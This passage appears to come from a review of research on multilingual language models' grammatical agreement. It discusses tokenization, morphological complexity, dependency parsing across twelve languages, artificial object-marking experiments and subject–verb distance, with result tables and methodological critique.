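This is weak evidence because it comes from only four languages. Both explanations predict that English should come first and Spanish second, so they differ only in the order of Greek and Catalan. The models did better in Greek, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Also, many of the Catalan errors were spelling mistakes. For example, the plural of the invented word *fronja* should be *fronges*, but both people and models often wrote *fronjes*, which has the right ending but keeps the *j* instead of changing it to *g*.

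The number of speakers is also only a rough guide to how much text a language has. Pantelidou and colleagues point out that Catalan has a strong online presence for its size, while Hindi and Bengali have a weak one. By number of speakers, Urdu, with over 230 million, would belong much closer to Spanish than to Greek.

They also report that models would do better in the more complex of two languages with the same number of speakers. That result comes from a formula with four adjustable numbers, which could fit almost any set of four language averages, so it needs testing in more languages. The models are also older, and the best of them is GPT-4.

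### When the correct form has more tokens

Tokenizers usually keep common strings whole and split rarer ones, so one form of a verb may be a single token while another is two or three. Jumelet and colleagues found in a regression that the more extra tokens the correct form had, the weaker the model's preference for it. This was true of Llama-3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and the Goldfish models.

A tokenizer might treat the masculine *chalata*, "drives", as one token but split the feminine *chalati* into *chalat* and *i*. To choose the feminine form, a model then has to give a high probability first to *chalat* and then to *i*. A model that had learned exactly how the tokenizer splits words would not be at a disadvantage, since *chalat* would be a sign that a feminine ending was coming. But the two forms have no tokens in common, so a model that has learned when to use *chalata* may not have learned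 anything about when to use *chalat*.

The regression doesn't prove that splitting causes the errors. The form with more tokens is usually the rarer one, and models also did worse on rare forms in Basque and Georgian. Jumelet and colleagues accounted for how common each language is, but not how common each verb form is. A clearer test would be to train the same model twice on the same text, with a different tokenizer each time.

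*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on tokenizers. It reports that splitting words between stems and endings substantially reduced the disadvantage of morphologically rich languages, compared with the standard method, which often splits words elsewhere.

Word splitting also affects how much content a model's training text contains. If a language needs twice as many tokens to express the same content, a billion training tokens contain half as much content. A tokenizer shared by many languages may also reserve few of its tokens for that language. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* reports that the gap between morphologically simple and rich languages becomes much smaller after allowing for these two effects. Some of the apparent effect of word splitting is therefore due to a shortage of text, and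 some of the apparent effect of grammar may be due to either.

### Is rich morphology harder to learn?

An earlier comparison of 50 languages found that models did worse in agglutinative languages, which add endings one after another as Turkish does, than in fusional ones, where a single ending often combines several meanings. One proposed reason is that many word forms in agglutinative languages are rare. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2024), Arnett and Bergen call the result surprising because children learn complex systems of endings early, especially if the endings are regular and easy to separate. One might therefore expect languages with such endings to be easier for models too.

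The Goldfish scores offer a rough check, because the models had read similar amounts of text.

| Language | Type | Goldfish | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | Agglutinative | 97.5% | 99.1% |
| Kazakh | Agglutinative | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| Finnish | Mostly agglutinative | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| Turkish | Agglutinative | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| German | Fusional | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Spanish | Fusional | 96.1% | 97.7% |
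| Czech | Fusional | 92.2% | 96.2% |
| Hebrew | Fusional | 85.9% | 90.7% |

These results show no clear penalty for agglutinative languages. The comparison between Turkish and Hebrew isn't entirely fair, since the filter removed Turkish plural subjects, and Hebrew verbs must match the subject's gender while Turkish verbs don't. The 50-language comparison measured how well models predict text in general, but a language could be harder to predict without its agreement being harder to learn.

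### Parsing in twelve languages

Guan, Buzaaba and Fellbaum (2026) found in *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* that morphology had a small effect after allowing for the amount of data. They trained programs to work out which word in a sentence depends on which, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. The 12 languages ranged from French, with 10,000 training sentences, to Xhosa, with 369.

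They compared two transformers, which had already read text in many languages, with an older LSTM design:

Relative error = (LSTM's score − transformer's score) / (100 − LSTM's score)

A positive relative error means that the transformer made more errors than the LSTM. In Xhosa, the LSTM scored 70.4 and the transformer AfroXLMR scored 66.0, so the relative error was 0.15, or about 15% more errors. Guan and colleagues measured complexity by counting the different word forms in stretches of 500 words, because richer morphology usually produces more forms.

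The amount of annotated text mattered much more than complexity. Ten times as many training sentences lowered the relative error by 0.32 to 0.39, depending on the transformer. An increase of one standard deviation in complexity, slightly less than the difference between Afrikaans and Romanian, raised the error by 0.04 to 0.05.

Even this modest effect is uncertain. Xhosa has both the smallest treebank and the highest complexity, so it strongly influences the estimate, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. In Turkish, which has the second-highest complexity, both transformers made about 17% fewer errors than the LSTM. The count of different words also depends on subject matter and style. The measure compares two designs, so it can't show whether complex languages are harder for both.

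### Artificial object marking

An artificial language allows a cleaner test because researchers can change one rule and keep everything else the same. Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, made 18 versions of a collection of English subtitles (about 184 million tokens), each with a different rule for adding a marker after subjects or objects, and trained a separate small GPT-2 model on each version.

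Under one rule, for example, the marker P follows only animate objects, so "The doctor helped the boy P" is correct and "I read the book P" is not. This rule resembles the use of *ko* in Urdu. The reverse rule marks only inanimate objects.

| Rules compared | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Marks the less usual kind of subject or object | 85% |
| Marks the more usual kind | 68% |
| Depends on one noun | 77% |
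| Depends on comparing subject and object | 59% |
| Marks objects | 79% |
| Marks subjects | 74% |

The first two rows and the last two include only rules that depend on one noun. Since all the models were trained on nearly the same text, differences this large are good evidence that some marking systems are harder to learn than others. The models nearly always put markers in the right place in the sentence but had trouble with when to use them.

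Human languages also tend to mark the less usual kind of noun. Objects are more often things than people, and Urdu marks objects with *ko* mainly when they are people or specific things. *Ko* therefore resembles the easier rules in the experiment, which depend on one noun and mark the less usual kind.

How often the marker appeared doesn't fully explain the results. Models generally did better with the rarer markers. For example, the rule for animate objects marked 10.6% of the relevant clauses, while its reverse marked 89.4%. Among the easier rules that depended on one noun, frequency and accuracy were almost unrelated. But Deng and colleagues couldn't vary frequency independently of the rule, because animate objects are always less common than inanimate ones in their text.

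The scoring method may also have exaggerated the difference. The two sentences in each pair differ in length by one or two markers, and Deng and colleagues compared their average scores per token. As in the earlier example with *ko*, a very common marker can improve a sentence's average even where it doesn't belong. This would lower accuracy most under the rules that mark nearly every clause. Scoring the same pairs by total probability would show how large the effect is.

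Each result comes from a single training run of one small model design. English word order already identifies the subject and object, so the markers were less useful to these models than *ne* and *ko* are to a reader of Urdu. None of the rules involved aspect or changed the verb's agreement.

### Distance between subject and verb

Adeeba and colleagues blamed some of the Urdu errors on the distance between subject and verb, but Jumelet and colleagues found no harm from distance itself when their regression separated it from the effect of the words in between. Nouns in the gap weakened the preference for the correct verb if they didn't match the subject and strengthened it if they did. A longer gap has room for more misleading nouns, so researchers could easily blame distance for errors those nouns cause if their test doesn't separate the two.

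The Hindi and Swahili results fit this explanation, since extra words lowered accuracy only in Swahili, where they agreed with the wrong noun.
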